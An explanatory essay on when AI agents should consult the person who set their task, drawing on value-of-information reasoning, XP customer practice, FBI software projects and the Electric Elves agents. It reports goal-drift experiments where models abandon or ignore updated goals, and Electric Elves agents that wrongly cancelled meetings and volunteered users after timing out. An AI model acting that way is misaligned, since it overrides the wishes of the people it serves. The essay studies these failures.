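# Keeping the person who set a task available while an AI agent carries it out

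## The question, and the terms needed to discuss it

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as reading files, running code, filling in forms and sending messages, and uses the results to choose its next step. People now give agents tasks that run for hours or days, and often describe the task only once, at the start. That description tends to leave things out, and circumstances change while the agent works. One remedy is for the person who set the task to stay available, so that the agent can ask about what it does not know and the person can correct what it is doing. This takes up the person's attention and the agent's time, so the question is whether it is worthwhile, and for what kinds of work.

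Armies faced the same difficulty long before software existed. In December 1944 the Japanese army sent Hiroo Onoda, an intelligence officer, to the Philippine island of Lubang. His last orders, according to Mike Dash History's *Final straggler* (2015), were to retreat inland, harass the Allied forces and stay alive until the army came back, which might take three years or five. Japan surrendered in September 1945, but Onoda kept fighting until 1974. At least four searches tried to reach him, with relatives pleading over loudspeakers and aircraft dropping leaflets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hiroo Onoda dies at 91; last Japanese soldier to surrender after WWII*. Onoda said in 2010 that the leaflets were full of mistakes, "so I judged it was a plot by the Americans" (The Independent, *Hiroo Onoda*). He gave up only when his former commander, Major Yoshimi Taniguchi, flew in and withdrew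 the order face to face. By then Onoda and his companions had killed some 30 islanders and wounded 100. HistoryNet points out that the victims were unarmed civilians, that his autobiography leaves out their deaths, and that he had looted a transistor radio in 1965, so he may well have known more than he admitted. If his account is true, he received repeated messages that the war was over and believed none until one came from the man who had given the order.

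The *specifier* is the person who set the goal of a task and can say what it means or change it. A *delegated task* is work that an agent carries out over many steps without the specifier directing each one. In delegating the work, the specifier also leaves some decisions to the agent. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, a study of users' complaints, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who asks an agent to "fix a piece of code" and leaves it to decide how to interpret the request, what to do and how to report back. They consider this unavoidable because people delegate in ordinary language and at a high level.

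A *channel* is any working way for the agent to reach the specifier, or the specifier the agent, while the task runs. A message has not got through if the recipient takes it for a trick. The agent uses *clarifying questions* to ask the specifier for missing or uncertain information. The specifier uses *mid-task corrections* to add to the request, change it, withdraw it or stop the work. Questions depend on the agent recognising that it lacks something, while corrections depend on the specifier seeing that something has gone wrong, and there is reason to doubt that people always notice. Mittal and colleagues presented concrete failures to 73 experienced users of agents, who judged the most severe ones to be also the hardest to notice. These ratings don't measure what people actually catch, but they suggest that a specifier who waits for visible problems may wait too long.

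### Three different faults

An agent can end up doing the wrong thing for quite different reasons, and a channel does not help equally with all of them.

An *underspecified task* is one whose description lacked needed information from the start. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts the gaps by what is missing. The goal may be unclear, as when "Write the summary" doesn't specify an audience or length. A constraint may be missing, as when "List top customers" doesn't specify whether to rank them by revenue or by number of orders. The agent may not know which input to use, or may lack context that insiders take for granted, such as who "the team" is. In an example from *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), an agent producing a quarterly report takes 30 actions on the wrong table before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters.

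An agent can resolve some gaps in its instructions without help. For example, if the company's accounts show that it reports by fiscal year, the agent only has to look. A *blocker* is a gap or contradiction in the instructions that the agent cannot resolve by looking or reasoning. The agent has to choose between asking and guessing only when it reaches a blocker.

A *stale goal* was right when the specifier set it, but the specifier would no longer endorse it, because facts or wishes have changed. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents that use apps on someone's behalf, includes a customer who wants to exchange a shirt for a larger size that turns out to be out of stock. The agent can discover the shortage by itself, but it cannot tell from this whether the customer would now prefer another size or a refund. Wishes can also change when the facts do not. *When Users Change Their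 Minds* (2026) studies requests in which the user replaces one item, such as the programming language, or withdraws it altogether. The original request would then be out of date, however carefully the user had worded it.

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) defines *goal drift* as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its original instructions. The specifier's wishes haven't changed, so the instructions still contain the right goal and the agent needs only a reminder, which could come from the specifier, a colleague or a piece of software.

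Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had language models manage a simulated share portfolio for profit while exposing them to news items and messages that pushed them to abandon that goal. Over 30 steps, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o-mini, kept to the goal with only minor fluctuations. However, when other models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the exact pattern may not hold. Still, drift that an agent picks up from the record of earlier work looks like a bigger worry than drift caused by pressure alone.

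In another test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the instructions after 15 steps, telling the agent to minimise emissions instead of maximising profit. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. The paper counts this as drift too, but it is better to call it a stale goal, because the specifier's wishes had changed and the agent did not act on the new instructions it had been given. However, no message announced the switch. The researchers had only edited the text at the top of a long history of actions aimed at profit, and an explicit correction might have worked better.

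### A channel is not step-by-step approval

A person can be available to an agent without having to approve everything it does, and *AppWorld-UL* distinguishes the two. In some of its tasks, the agent has found the only way forward, but the user wants a say before it proceeds, for instance if the price of a purchase has gone up. In others, the agent lacks information or the goal itself needs revising. An agent requests approval when it has already chosen an action and needs a yes or no. It asks a clarifying question to learn something that could change which action it chooses.

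Step-by-step approval also demands more of the person, who has to read every action, including the many that nobody would have doubted, and the work stops whenever that person is away. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user who "babysits" most of an agent's actions and finds that the job takes several times longer than doing it alone. With a channel, the agent keeps working by default and contacts the specifier when there is something to settle.

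Mixed arrangements are possible and probably sensible. A *scope of autonomy* is an agreed statement of what an agent may do, how much it may spend, how long the permission lasts, and when the agent must ask. It can require approval only for *irreversible actions*, which nobody can undo with reasonable effort or expense, such as sending an email or deleting data without a backup.

### What a question is worth

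Whether the agent should ask about a particular gap is a problem that decision theory has had a tool for since the 1960s. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, who credit the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966), apply it to language-model agents. The *value of information* is the expected result when the agent learns something before it acts, minus the best expected result when it does not. For a question $q$ with possible answers $y$,

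$$\mathrm{VoI}(q)=\sum_{y}p(y\mid q)\,\max_{a}\mathbb{E}[U(\theta,a)\mid y]\;-\;\max_{a}\mathbb{E}[U(\theta,a)]$$

where $\theta$ is what the specifier really wants, $a$ is an action open to the agent, and $U$ measures how well that action serves that want. The agent should ask if the value exceeds the cost of asking, and otherwise get on with the work.

Suppose a request has two possible readings, and the agent gives one a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3. Acting on the right reading earns 100 points, and acting on the wrong one loses 50. If the agent guesses, it should pick the likelier reading, which yields 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = 55 points on average. If it asks and gets a true answer, it earns 100 points minus a penalty for the interruption. The value of the information is therefore 45 points, and asking is better than guessing as long as the penalty is smaller than that. If the agent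 is instead 98% sure of one reading, guessing yields 98 − 1 = 97 points. The value of the information falls to 3 points, so even a small interruption outweighs it.

The limit on what a question may cost depends on the stakes as much as on the doubt. If the chance stays at 0.98 but the wrong reading costs 1,000, because the action is irreversible, the limit rises back to 22. The limit falls if mistakes are easy to repair. Suppose that at the original odds the specifier would notice a wrong guess at once, and that fixing it would cost 20 in all, after which the job would still be worth 100. Guessing then yields 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 = 94, so a question has to cost less than 6. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that makes this comparison. In a question-answering test with a simulated user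 who could correct its answers, the assistant often concluded that asking first gained nothing over answering and accepting a correction. That conclusion depends on the user noticing the error.

Information can greatly affect the outcome of a plan and still be of no use to the agent, if it doesn't change which plan is best. In an example from *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), an agent must choose the most profitable blend for a sweet factory using out-of-date price records. The true price of glucose syrup cuts the best attainable profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend the same, so the agent has no reason to ask for it. Asking about maltose is useful because its true price changes the best blend. The four language models that Tang and colleagues tested were not good at telling such facts apart. Across 43 planning tasks, they uncovered 39–52% of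 the facts that would change the best plan, and 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that would not.

A more basic weakness is that the formula relies on the agent's own probability estimates. Dong and colleagues get these by prompting the model to state how likely each reading is and to simulate the user's replies. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned rule in 18 of 20 settings. But an agent that assigns a probability of 0.98 to a reading that should get 0.7 will calculate a limit of 3 instead of 45, and won't ask the user when it should.

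The burden of asking is also hard to measure. Pu and colleagues break it into interruption, waiting and lost trust. The specifier has to drop other work and recall what the task was about. The agent may sit idle until the reply comes, which can take a minute or a night. Someone who gets too many questions begins to doubt that the agent is useful. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question, which is convenient but surely understates the burden of the tenth question in an afternoon.

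### Doing without a channel

The obvious way to try to make the channel unnecessary is to specify the task better at the start, and Tang and colleagues provide strong evidence for this approach. When their four models received every relevant fact in the opening brief, the first plan was impossible to carry out on 5–28% of tasks, depending on the model. When the models had to ask for the facts, the figure was 58–98%. The comparison somewhat understates the value of asking, since the rules forbade a useful answer to the general question "any other constraints?", which a sensible colleague would probably try first. It also favours the brief, whose writers knew exactly which facts the agent lacked. People who set real tasks often don't know this, and some of the facts arise only later, when a driver calls in sick or a road closes.

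People do not reliably volunteer what they know, either. In sessions with 19 human participants, 43% of the replies to a wrong plan left out the fact needed to correct it. Even so, the exchange achieved much of what a full brief did. On the 22 tasks where one model planned with these participants, 33% of first plans were infeasible, but fewer than 8% were after at most two revisions. With a full brief, the final figure was just under 4%. Outside a test, the agent may already have acted on the first plan by the time the person corrects it.

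Another way is to state the purpose along with the task, so that the agent can adapt alone. If a customer mentions that the shirt is for a wedding on Saturday, the agent can better choose between a refund, a different colour and a different shop. The customer only has to add one sentence at the start and can then leave the task alone, and the agent can handle changes it can see well. But if the wedding is called off and the agent has no way to know, it will buy the shirt anyway. It may also read more into the purpose than the customer meant, for example by ordering a tie to go with the shirt.

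Finally, the agent's permission can expire after a set time or sum of money unless the specifier renews it. This requires only a clock or a spending meter, and it limits how long an agent that nobody can reach can do damage by pursuing an outdated goal. It doesn't clarify an unclear request, and stopping may cause harm if the permission expires partway through a task such as moving a database.

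## Software projects: the customer who sits with the team

Long before AI agents existed, companies that commissioned software had to decide how available to be while other people built it. A client says what a program should do, others work on it for months or years, and by the time they deliver it the client may want something else. Architects and lawyers face the same problem, but software teams have tried opposite solutions and kept records of schedules, defects and costs. Their experience is therefore probably the closest human record of the value of keeping the person who set a task available.

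In a conventional *waterfall* project, users stated everything they wanted at the start, and then a team designed, wrote and tested the program. Changing a program seemed to become far more expensive as the work went on, so it made sense to make the biggest decisions first. But Beck (1999) writes in *Embracing Change with Extreme Programming* that users did not know exactly what they wanted, contradicted themselves and changed their minds. A waterfall project could therefore have an underspecified task, a blocker and a stale goal at the same time, perhaps without anyone noticing until the end.

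Kent Beck, a software engineer, proposed Extreme Programming (XP) instead. An XP team plans, designs, codes and tests a little at a time, and its rules require a customer to sit with the team full-time. The "customer" comes from the business side and will benefit from the program. Martin Fowler, another software engineer, explains in *Onsite Customer* (2004) that this person may keep a regular job but must be physically present, and that a group fills the role more often than one person does.

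### What the customers did at Chrysler

XP took shape in C3, a project to give Chrysler a single payroll program for some 86,000 employees. The first attempt began in January 1995 under a fixed-price contract. Chet Hendrickson, a member of the team, recalls in Beck's article that the resulting program got most employees' pay wrong and would have needed about 100 days to produce a monthly payroll. The team asked Beck to help make it faster. He persuaded Chrysler's managers to throw the code away and start again in 1996.

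In *Chrysler Goes to "Extremes"* (Distributed Computing, 1998), the team described how it then worked. Each piece of work began as a *story*, a feature that a customer described on a card and that should take one to three weeks to build. On the first Monday of every three-week cycle, the customers picked the stories they wanted next and talked them through until the developers understood them. The developers broke the stories into tasks and estimated how long each would take. If the total exceeded the available time, the customers removed the least important stories, and if time was left, they added some.

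For the rest of the cycle, the customers sat right beside the developers' room, and developers walked over to ask them questions. Everyone stood in a circle once a day to report progress. Customers also joined the design sessions for anything interesting. Beck adds that when two programmers starting a task were unsure of its scope, they met with the customer for 15 minutes. The people answering knew payroll firsthand. In *Correction*, the blogger Allan Kelly reports that Hendrickson later told him the team had direct access to the payroll staff. Kelly had assumed that a business analyst relayed the requirements.

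The customers also used tests to decide when the program was good enough to release. They owned more than 600, and the team updated a graph of the scores every day. A typical test described an employee, paid that employee and checked tens or hundreds of results. Such a test is a written answer to a question that would otherwise come up again with every change to the code, and developers can consult it without interrupting anyone.

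When an XP customer won't take part, Beck writes, programmers "simply don't go ahead based on their own guesses." They should show the customer what the silence will lead to, and if nobody cares enough to fix the problem, perhaps the project isn't worth continuing. This is stricter than the value-of-information rule, under which a programmer would guess whenever a mistake was likely to do less harm than asking. Beck's rule is easier to defend when the customer sits a few steps away and asking takes almost no effort.

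Customers could change their minds, but each change had to wait its turn and delayed other work. In the first version of XP, the team assigned stories to every cycle up to the next release. The team got better results with less planning when the customer chose only the stories for the current cycle. A new idea went on the pile, and if it still seemed urgent one or two weeks later, the customer could pick it in place of something else. The team and the customer therefore exchanged questions and answers all day, but new requirements came in at planning meetings, where everyone could see what they would displace.

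The program was ready for tuning and trial runs against the old system 33 weeks after the restart. It went live in May 1997 and paid about 10,000 people. The launch was later than the team had hoped because matching the new output to the old payroll files took longer than expected, and because the team avoided launching in pay periods with special processing, which ruled out November to April. Access to the customer had little to do with the delay.

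### What happened when the customer changed

The rest of the plan failed. In October 1998 the team wrote that the program would be paying another 16,000 employees by the end of that month and the remaining 60,000 from mid-1999. A year later, Hendrickson reported that it was paying only a pilot group of the 16,000. Fowler, a part-time consultant to the project until late 1996, writes in *C3* (2004) that new development stopped in 1999 and Chrysler later moved the live payroll back to its old software.

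C3 had lost its first customer. According to an account by Hendrickson, cited in Keefer's *Extreme Programming Considered Harmful for Reliable Software Development* (2002), the customer burned out and left after a few months, and the project never found an adequate replacement. Keefer is an open critic of XP, but Hendrickson was an enthusiast with no obvious reason to invent the story.

The second customer may have had a different goal from the team's. An anonymous contributor to C2 Wiki's *Was Chrysler Comprehensive Compensation Success*, a page on which programmers argued about C3, quotes him as saying after the cancellation that he had never thought the idea was really to launch the system for the later groups. If he said so and meant it, the person with the final say on scope did not share the goal the team had announced in a magazine, and daily contact had not revealed the difference.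 This can happen when developers spend months asking a customer about details such as overtime pay without asking what the project is for.

But the quotation is second-hand, and it is a convenient thing to say about a project that someone has just cancelled. Chrysler had also merged with Daimler-Benz in 1998, which could have changed the company's priorities regardless of who sat with the team. Fowler had seen no well-informed analysis of the cancellation. So C3 is weak evidence that losing the customer makes a project fail, though decent evidence that the role is hard to refill.

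XP itself made the customer harder to replace. As a critical article in Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, points out, XP teams generally did not write requirements down in detail, because they could always ask the customer. The customer might have to remember a thousand requirements and recall any of them on demand. When that person leaves, the team loses whatever requirements the tests do not cover.

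### How much of the customer's time it takes

In *On-site customer in an XP project*, Koskela and Abrahamsson (2004) tracked a customer who was present with the team close to 100% of the time in a controlled case study. Helping the developers took only 21% of his work effort, or a little over eight hours of a 40-hour week. In principle, he could spend the rest on other work, if that work could stand the interruptions. This was a single project, and another team might well need twice or half as much help, but it suggests that keeping a channel open takes up much less of a person's time than the hours it is open.

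Studies of commercial projects are gloomier. Martin, Biddle and Noble, in *The XP Customer Role in Practice*, found in a series of case studies that customers had a pressured, stressful job that they might not be able to keep up. Martin's doctoral thesis, *The Role of Customers in Extreme Programming Projects*, reports that teams considered the on-site customer a drastic improvement on working from documents, but that the customers were consistently under pressure and worked long hours.

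These findings are compatible with the 21%, because answering the developers is only part of the customer's job. The customer also has to deal with the people who fund the project and those who will use it, and keep the trust of both the business and the team. *XP Customer Practices* (2009), a follow-up by the same three researchers, drew on interviews with 66 people in 11 projects. At one company, which the researchers call SwiftCorp, programmers were annoyed with a customer who gave them stories with too little detail, and sometimes too few to fill a cycle. One programmer offered to help write some, to see if it was really so hard. He was humbled to find that someone first had to find the people in the business who wanted a feature and get them to explain what they wanted.

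The customer in that story did not have the answers, so more questions from the team would only have added to the customer's queue. The person who sets a task may know their own taste very well and still need a week to find out what the finance department will accept. The usual picture of a channel, in which one side knows and the other asks, does not cover this case.

Some of the projects had found ways to lighten the load:

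- At OwlCorp, two users shared the role and made nearly all decisions together. One of them thought it would be too hard to be the only businessperson among 10 or 15 technical people.
- At SparrowCorp, two analysts each looked after about half of the regions that would use the software, then agreed on a single answer for the developers.
- On another project, the programmers spent a whole cycle on technical chores of their own choosing, while the customers stepped away to work out what the next release should contain.

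The last arrangement is clever because it keeps the team productive while nobody can yet say what the goal is. The evidence for all the arrangements comes from interviews and observation, so it shows how teams relieved their customers but not how many hours that saved.

Some people in the field came to think that XP had set up the customer's role badly. According to *The Mistake at the Heart of Agile* (2011), a report of a conference talk, the programmer Michael Feathers said that strictly separating business from technology had turned the customer into a gatekeeper, which was very stressful, and that teams work better when the roles mix. XP later moved toward mixing them with its "Whole Team" practice.

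Even a customer with enough time can mislead a team, because the team may assume that this one person speaks for everyone who will use the program. Koskela and Abrahamsson warn that having a customer in the room can leave people falsely confident about the program. In *Usability assessment of an extreme programming project*, Jokela and Abrahamsson found that close co-operation with the customer in a controlled XP project did not guarantee a usable product. To guard against this, several teams in Martin's research took working versions on what the researchers call roadshows. One software company met about once a quarter with a group of its outside clients, who explained how they used the product and where it gave them trouble.

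### When the customer stays away

Many teams never get a customer who sits with them. Hoda, Noble and Marshall (2011), in *The impact of inadequate customer collaboration on self-organizing Agile teams*, studied 30 practitioners from 16 software organisations in New Zealand and India over three years. All of them used *agile* methods, a family that includes XP and depends on the customer's help. Lack of customer involvement was one of the biggest challenges they faced. Teams had trouble getting requirements clarified and prioritised, and getting feedback on what they had built.

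Some teams coped by appointing a proxy, often one of their own analysts, to answer for the customer. Others asked the client to name an owner for each story, so that no one person had to be on call for everything. Others settled for a customer who came only to demonstrations of finished work. When a team was waiting for an answer about a story, it could move that story down the list and start another.

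These substitutes are not equally good. Moving a story down the list does little harm as long as the team has other work to do, and the eventual answer still comes from someone entitled to give it. A proxy answers faster but can be wrong, and developers may then treat a colleague's guess as the customer's decision. The study can't show how often that happened, since it relied on what practitioners said about their own projects and had no comparison group.

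### What larger samples add

Case studies show how a customer helps or gets in the way, but it takes many projects to see whether teams with more contact do better on average. In *Developing Products on "Internet Time"*, MacCormack, Verganti and Iansiti (2001) analysed 29 completed projects in the Internet software industry. Projects tended to perform better if they got market feedback earlier, invested more in the program's overall design, or had developers who had worked on more generations of products. The design matters here because feedback is useful only if the team can still act on it, and a well-divided program is easier to change late.

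The customers in that study mostly gave feedback by trying an early version, which is different from answering questions. People who struggle to describe what they want can often say what is wrong with something in front of them. XP also relied on this by putting working software into production at least every few months.

In a meta-analysis, He and King (2008) statistically combined the results of 82 studies of what happens when future users help develop an information system. They described the benefit as minimal to moderate. It was somewhat stronger for users' attitudes and behaviour, such as satisfaction with the system, than for productivity. These results give little reason to expect a channel to users to transform a project. They also fit the warning about false confidence, since people who have helped to shape a system may like it more than its performance justifies.

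*Does Agile Work?* (Serrador and Pinto, 2015) used survey data on 1,002 projects from several industries and countries. Projects that made more use of agile methods scored higher on efficiency (budget, schedule and scope) and stakeholder satisfaction. This is only indirect evidence about the effect of having a customer on the team, because agile teams also work in short cycles and test constantly, and the survey could not separate the effects of each practice.

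A project at Ford shows how easily the results of one practice can be credited to another. Don Wells reports in Beck's article that customers and managers on a cost-analysis project rejected XP's planning meetings because they weren't used to negotiating schedules. The team then concentrated on automatic tests, and after a year bug reports had fallen by 40%. In a survey this would probably count as a successful agile project, although the part that involved the customer had failed.

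Late requests for changes can add rework and delay, but they often come from clients who have only just seen a problem. *Programming in the eXtreme* (DeHondt and Brandyberry, 2007) cites a study by Gopal, Mukhopadhyay and Krishnan in which clients who asked for rework late in a project considerably increased both the amount of rework and the delay. Volatile requirements had an even stronger influence on rework. Cutting off contact with the clients would have prevented the rework but left the problems in the finished program.

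None of this research assigned customers to projects at random, so cause and effect can run either way. A customer may turn up more often because the project is going well, or stay away because it is already hopeless. Well-run companies may both release staff to sit with developers and hire better developers. Self-reports are also a problem, because a manager who rates a project as a success is likely to remember its customer as helpful. Still, the averages make it unlikely that involving the customer usually does harm, and they suggest a modest benefit in the typical project. They are little help in estimating the value of answering a particular question at the right time, which is what matters to an agent that has to choose between asking and guessing.

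### The FBI's two case systems

A specifier who is always there can also keep changing the task. Before Ford's team adopted XP, its analysts wanted modifications and new functions before every run of the program, and Wells writes that the developers "never caught up." The best-known failure of this kind is the Virtual Case File, a program meant to replace the FBI's outdated system for managing investigations. The FBI hired the contractor SAIC in 2001 for a more modest job, which included putting a web interface on the old system, but asked for an entirely new system after the September 11 attacks. It abandoned the project in 2005, at a cost of about $170 million.

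SAIC had plenty of contact with its customer. Harry Goldstein's *Who Killed the Virtual Case File?* (2005), an investigation for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes six months of planning sessions in 2002 in which FBI agents and SAIC's engineers worked out together what the program should do. The requirements document ran to more than 800 pages, and changes continued after it was written.

A February 2005 audit by the Justice Department's Inspector General lists poorly defined and slowly evolving requirements among the main causes of the project's problems, rather than too much access for the FBI. It also found that the contract had no firm milestones, no required FBI reviews before work continued, and no penalties for lateness. Fifteen key managers had come and gone, including five permanent or acting chief information officers. SAIC could reach plenty of people with requests, but hardly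 anyone stayed long enough to turn those requests into stable priorities.

Changes to the requirements didn't cause all of the program's defects either. When the FBI refused to accept the program that SAIC delivered in December 2003, the two sides asked an arbitrator to rule on 59 disputed problems. According to Goldstein, the arbitrator attributed 19 of them to changes by the FBI and 40 to errors by SAIC.

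The FBI's next attempt, Sentinel, began in 2006 with another large contractor, Lockheed Martin, and a four-phase plan due to finish in December 2009. By the summer of 2010 the FBI had spent about $405 million of a $451 million budget, and the Inspector General found that it had received only two of the four phases. The FBI then took over the work with a much smaller team and an agile method called Scrum. The team worked in two-week cycles from a ranked list of stories. It missed its first target of September 2011, but Sentinel went into use across the Bureau in July 2012.

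The second half of Sentinel gave the specifier more access than Lockheed Martin's plan had, and it worked better. That counts against the theory that too much contact had ruined the Virtual Case File. The FBI had added a way of handling changes, much like Chrysler's, in which a new request had to compete with the others for a place in the next cycle. The comparison is imperfect, because by then the FBI had learned from one failure and could build on the phases it had already paid for. Still, the most likely fault in the Virtual Case File was that the FBI made changes, and SAIC accepted them, without anyone having to decide what each would cost and what should be dropped or postponed to make room for it.

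Sentinel also shows that software built to a customer's list can still fall short for its users. In a 2014 audit, the Inspector General surveyed Sentinel's users and found that only 42% of those who used the search function said they often got the results they needed.

### What carries over to AI agents

Of these practices, customer-owned tests carry over most easily to AI agents. An agent can run them as often as needed at almost no cost, and they remain available when the specifier goes home or changes jobs. They catch only mistakes that somebody anticipated, and they become outdated when the goal changes, so the specifier has to remember to update them.

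The separation of questions from changes should carry over to agents too. An agent could ask questions at any time, while non-urgent new requests wait for a natural break, with a short estimate of what they would delay or undo. That break may be minutes away instead of three weeks, so the wait matters less. An order to stop needs separate treatment. XP's planning rules hardly cover it, because a developer who is about to do something disastrous can hear a colleague shout across the room.

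The most obvious difference between agents and developers is that agents redo work faster. Two programmers who misunderstand a story may waste three weeks, while an agent might repair the same mistake in an hour. Value-of-information reasoning therefore implies that the agent should guess more often than the programmers did, and show the specifier a working draft where they would have asked a question. This holds only for code that nobody has used yet, because a fast rewrite of a payroll program does little to help once it has paid people the wrong amount. The specifier also has to inspect every new draft, which takes as long as it did before.

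Programmers and AI agents also differ in what they remember. The programmer at SwiftCorp who helped write stories took an understanding of the customer's work back to his team. An agent that starts each task afresh needs a written record of earlier answers, or it will ask again or guess at something the specifier has already settled.

The ratio of customers to workers is the most awkward part. On an XP team, one or two customers served perhaps a dozen developers, and many of those customers were overworked. A person today may direct many agents at once, each faster than a team. Suppose that an agent finishes in one day what took Chrysler's team a three-week cycle, and that it needs the same share of the specifier's effort over that cycle as the team that Koskela and Abrahamsson studied, which was 21%. The specifier would then need about three days (21% of 15 working days) to answer the questions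 that one agent raises in a day. Agents can reduce this load by looking things up and by putting questions aside while they work on something else, as Hoda's teams did with their stories. But on these assumptions, the specifier could not keep up with even one agent that was free to ask questions at any moment.

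## Three models of when an agent should consult: Tileworld, Electric Elves and the off-switch game

A programmer at Chrysler could walk over to the customer at any time, but a person directing several fast agents can't answer every question they might have, so the agents need a rule for when to consult. Researchers were designing such rules decades before language models. The basic value-of-information formula covers one question to someone who answers at once, and three of the researchers' models go further. Tileworld deals with plans that go out of date, Electric Elves with people who don't reply, and the off-switch game with whether an agent has any reason to let a person overrule it.

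### Tileworld: how often to reconsider

Tileworld is a simulated grid on which a robot earns points by pushing tiles into holes while the grid keeps changing. In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) made both the robot and the grid adjustable because they expected the best way to reconsider plans to depend on the environment.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this in a simpler version of Tileworld, where the robot only had to reach a hole before it vanished. A "bold" agent followed each planned route to the end before planning again, while a "cautious" agent reconsidered at every opportunity. The grid kept changing while the agent planned.

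The bold agents scored higher when the grid changed slowly, because the cautious ones kept re-examining plans that were still good. When it changed fast, the bold agents kept walking towards holes that no longer existed, so the cautious ones scored higher. Boldness also worked better when planning took a lot of time and computation, and caution when it took little. Agents did better if they filtered what they noticed, so that only some changes set off new planning.

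An agent with a stale goal is like a Tileworld robot walking towards a hole that has disappeared, except that the agent often can't see the change. It then has to ask, which takes up mainly the specifier's attention rather than computing time.

A rough illustration with invented numbers shows how often that would be worthwhile. Suppose that asking whether the goal still stands costs $c$ dollars, that the goal changes $r$ times an hour on average, and that the agent wastes $w$ dollars an hour by working on after a change. If it checks every $T$ hours, the checks cost $c/T$ per hour. A change comes on average halfway between two checks, so the agent works for about $T/2$ hours before it finds out. The total hourly cost is roughly

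$$C(T)=\frac{c}{T}+\frac{rwT}{2},\qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad T=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{rw}}$$

With $c$ = \$20, $w$ = \$50 and one change per 100 hours ($r$ = 0.01), the best interval is about 8.9 hours. With one change every 10 hours ($r$ = 0.1), it is about 2.8 hours. So when goals change ten times as often, the agent needs only about three times as many checks. The estimate doesn't have to be precise, since an interval twice as long as the best one raises the cost by only 25%. At the slower rate, an agent with an eight-hour task shouldn't check at all, because working without checking would waste about \$16 of work on average, and one check costs \$20.

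The formula assumes that changes are rare enough that two seldom occur between consecutive checks, and that the agent can undo its work, so a mistake wastes only the time spent. Neither the interval nor the eight-hour example applies to an irreversible action. Suppose the agent last checked four hours ago, at the slower rate of change, and is about to send a message that would do \$10,000 of damage if the goal had changed. The chance that it has changed is about 4%, so the expected loss is about \$400, while asking costs \$20. Even if the agent had checked 15 minutes ago, the expected loss would slightly exceed the cost of asking. The agent should therefore check just before the irreversible step, and can follow the schedule for the rest of the task.

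### Electric Elves: what to do when nobody answers

So far the specifier has answered immediately, but users of Electric Elves, a project at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, did not always do so. From June to December 2000, ten members of a research group each had an agent called Friday that ran day and night. It rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch, volunteered its user to give presentations and could track its user by GPS. When Milind Tambe, the group's leader, got stuck in traffic on a trip to fetch a visitor from the airport, the system could detect that he would miss a meeting, according to USC Viterbi's *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace*.

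The most common and most difficult decision was whether a user would get to a meeting on time. The user generally knew better than the agent but might be away from a screen, and colleagues might be sitting in the meeting room while the agent waited for a reply.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the first version handled this badly. It learned from examples what each user preferred and which decisions the user wanted to make in person. When it had learned to ask, it waited indefinitely for an answer, and everyone else had to wait too. The team then added a five-minute limit, after which the agent acted alone. Performance improved at first, but once the agents were running around the clock, they made some serious mistakes. Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its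 examples. It also volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. Pynadath's agent reached the time limit and wrongly cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting. Another agent postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

A fixed limit on how long the agent waits for a reply works poorly because response times vary by device. Users took about five minutes on average to answer a message on their workstation, but about an hour on a handheld device. If a reply is equally likely at every moment, the chance of getting one within five minutes is 63% on the workstation and 8% on the handheld. When the time ran out, the agent also chose without considering how much harm a mistake would do.

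The new version planned a sequence of moves in advance. It might ask the user, wait, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, ask again, and finally decide by itself. Postponing makes being without an answer less disruptive, because the other people can stay at their desks.

To compare sequences, Scerri and colleagues estimated how good the user's decision and the agent's own decision would be, how soon a reply would come, and how the cost of waiting would grow. If the agent asks, waits up to time $T$ and then acts, its expected utility is

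$$EU=\int_0^T p(t)\,\big[Q_u-W(t)\big]\,dt\;+\;P(\text{no reply by }T)\,\big[Q_a-W(T)\big]$$

where $p(t)$ is the probability density of a reply at time $t$, $Q_u$ and $Q_a$ are the expected quality of the user's and the agent's decisions, and $W(t)$ is what the waiting has cost by then. Postponing the meeting subtracts a fixed amount for the inconvenience and moves everyone back to an earlier, cheaper part of the waiting curve.

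The agent should take the decision back once the expected cost of waiting longer exceeds the expected gain from the user's better judgement. If that cost doesn't accelerate and the user stays equally likely to answer, this point may never come, in which case the agent should leave the decision with the user. Postponing a meeting helps most when the user is moderately likely to reply, because a user who is about to answer doesn't need the extra time and one who is unlikely to answer probably won't use it. Colleagues also find each new delay more annoying than the last, so the designers effectively ruled out postponing the same meeting a fourth time.

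Some of the expected utilities that the model gave for meetings were:

| Situation | Act at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then act | Ask, postpone, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user takes an active part and is in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user takes an active part but is away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user only listens and is away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

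The very large losses come from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so the fact that they are negative matters much more than their size. The smaller numbers are more interesting. Asking nearly triples the value of the decision when the user is important to a small meeting and is near a screen. When the user is only a listener and is away from a large meeting, asking gains nothing, and postponing the meeting for them makes the outcome worse.

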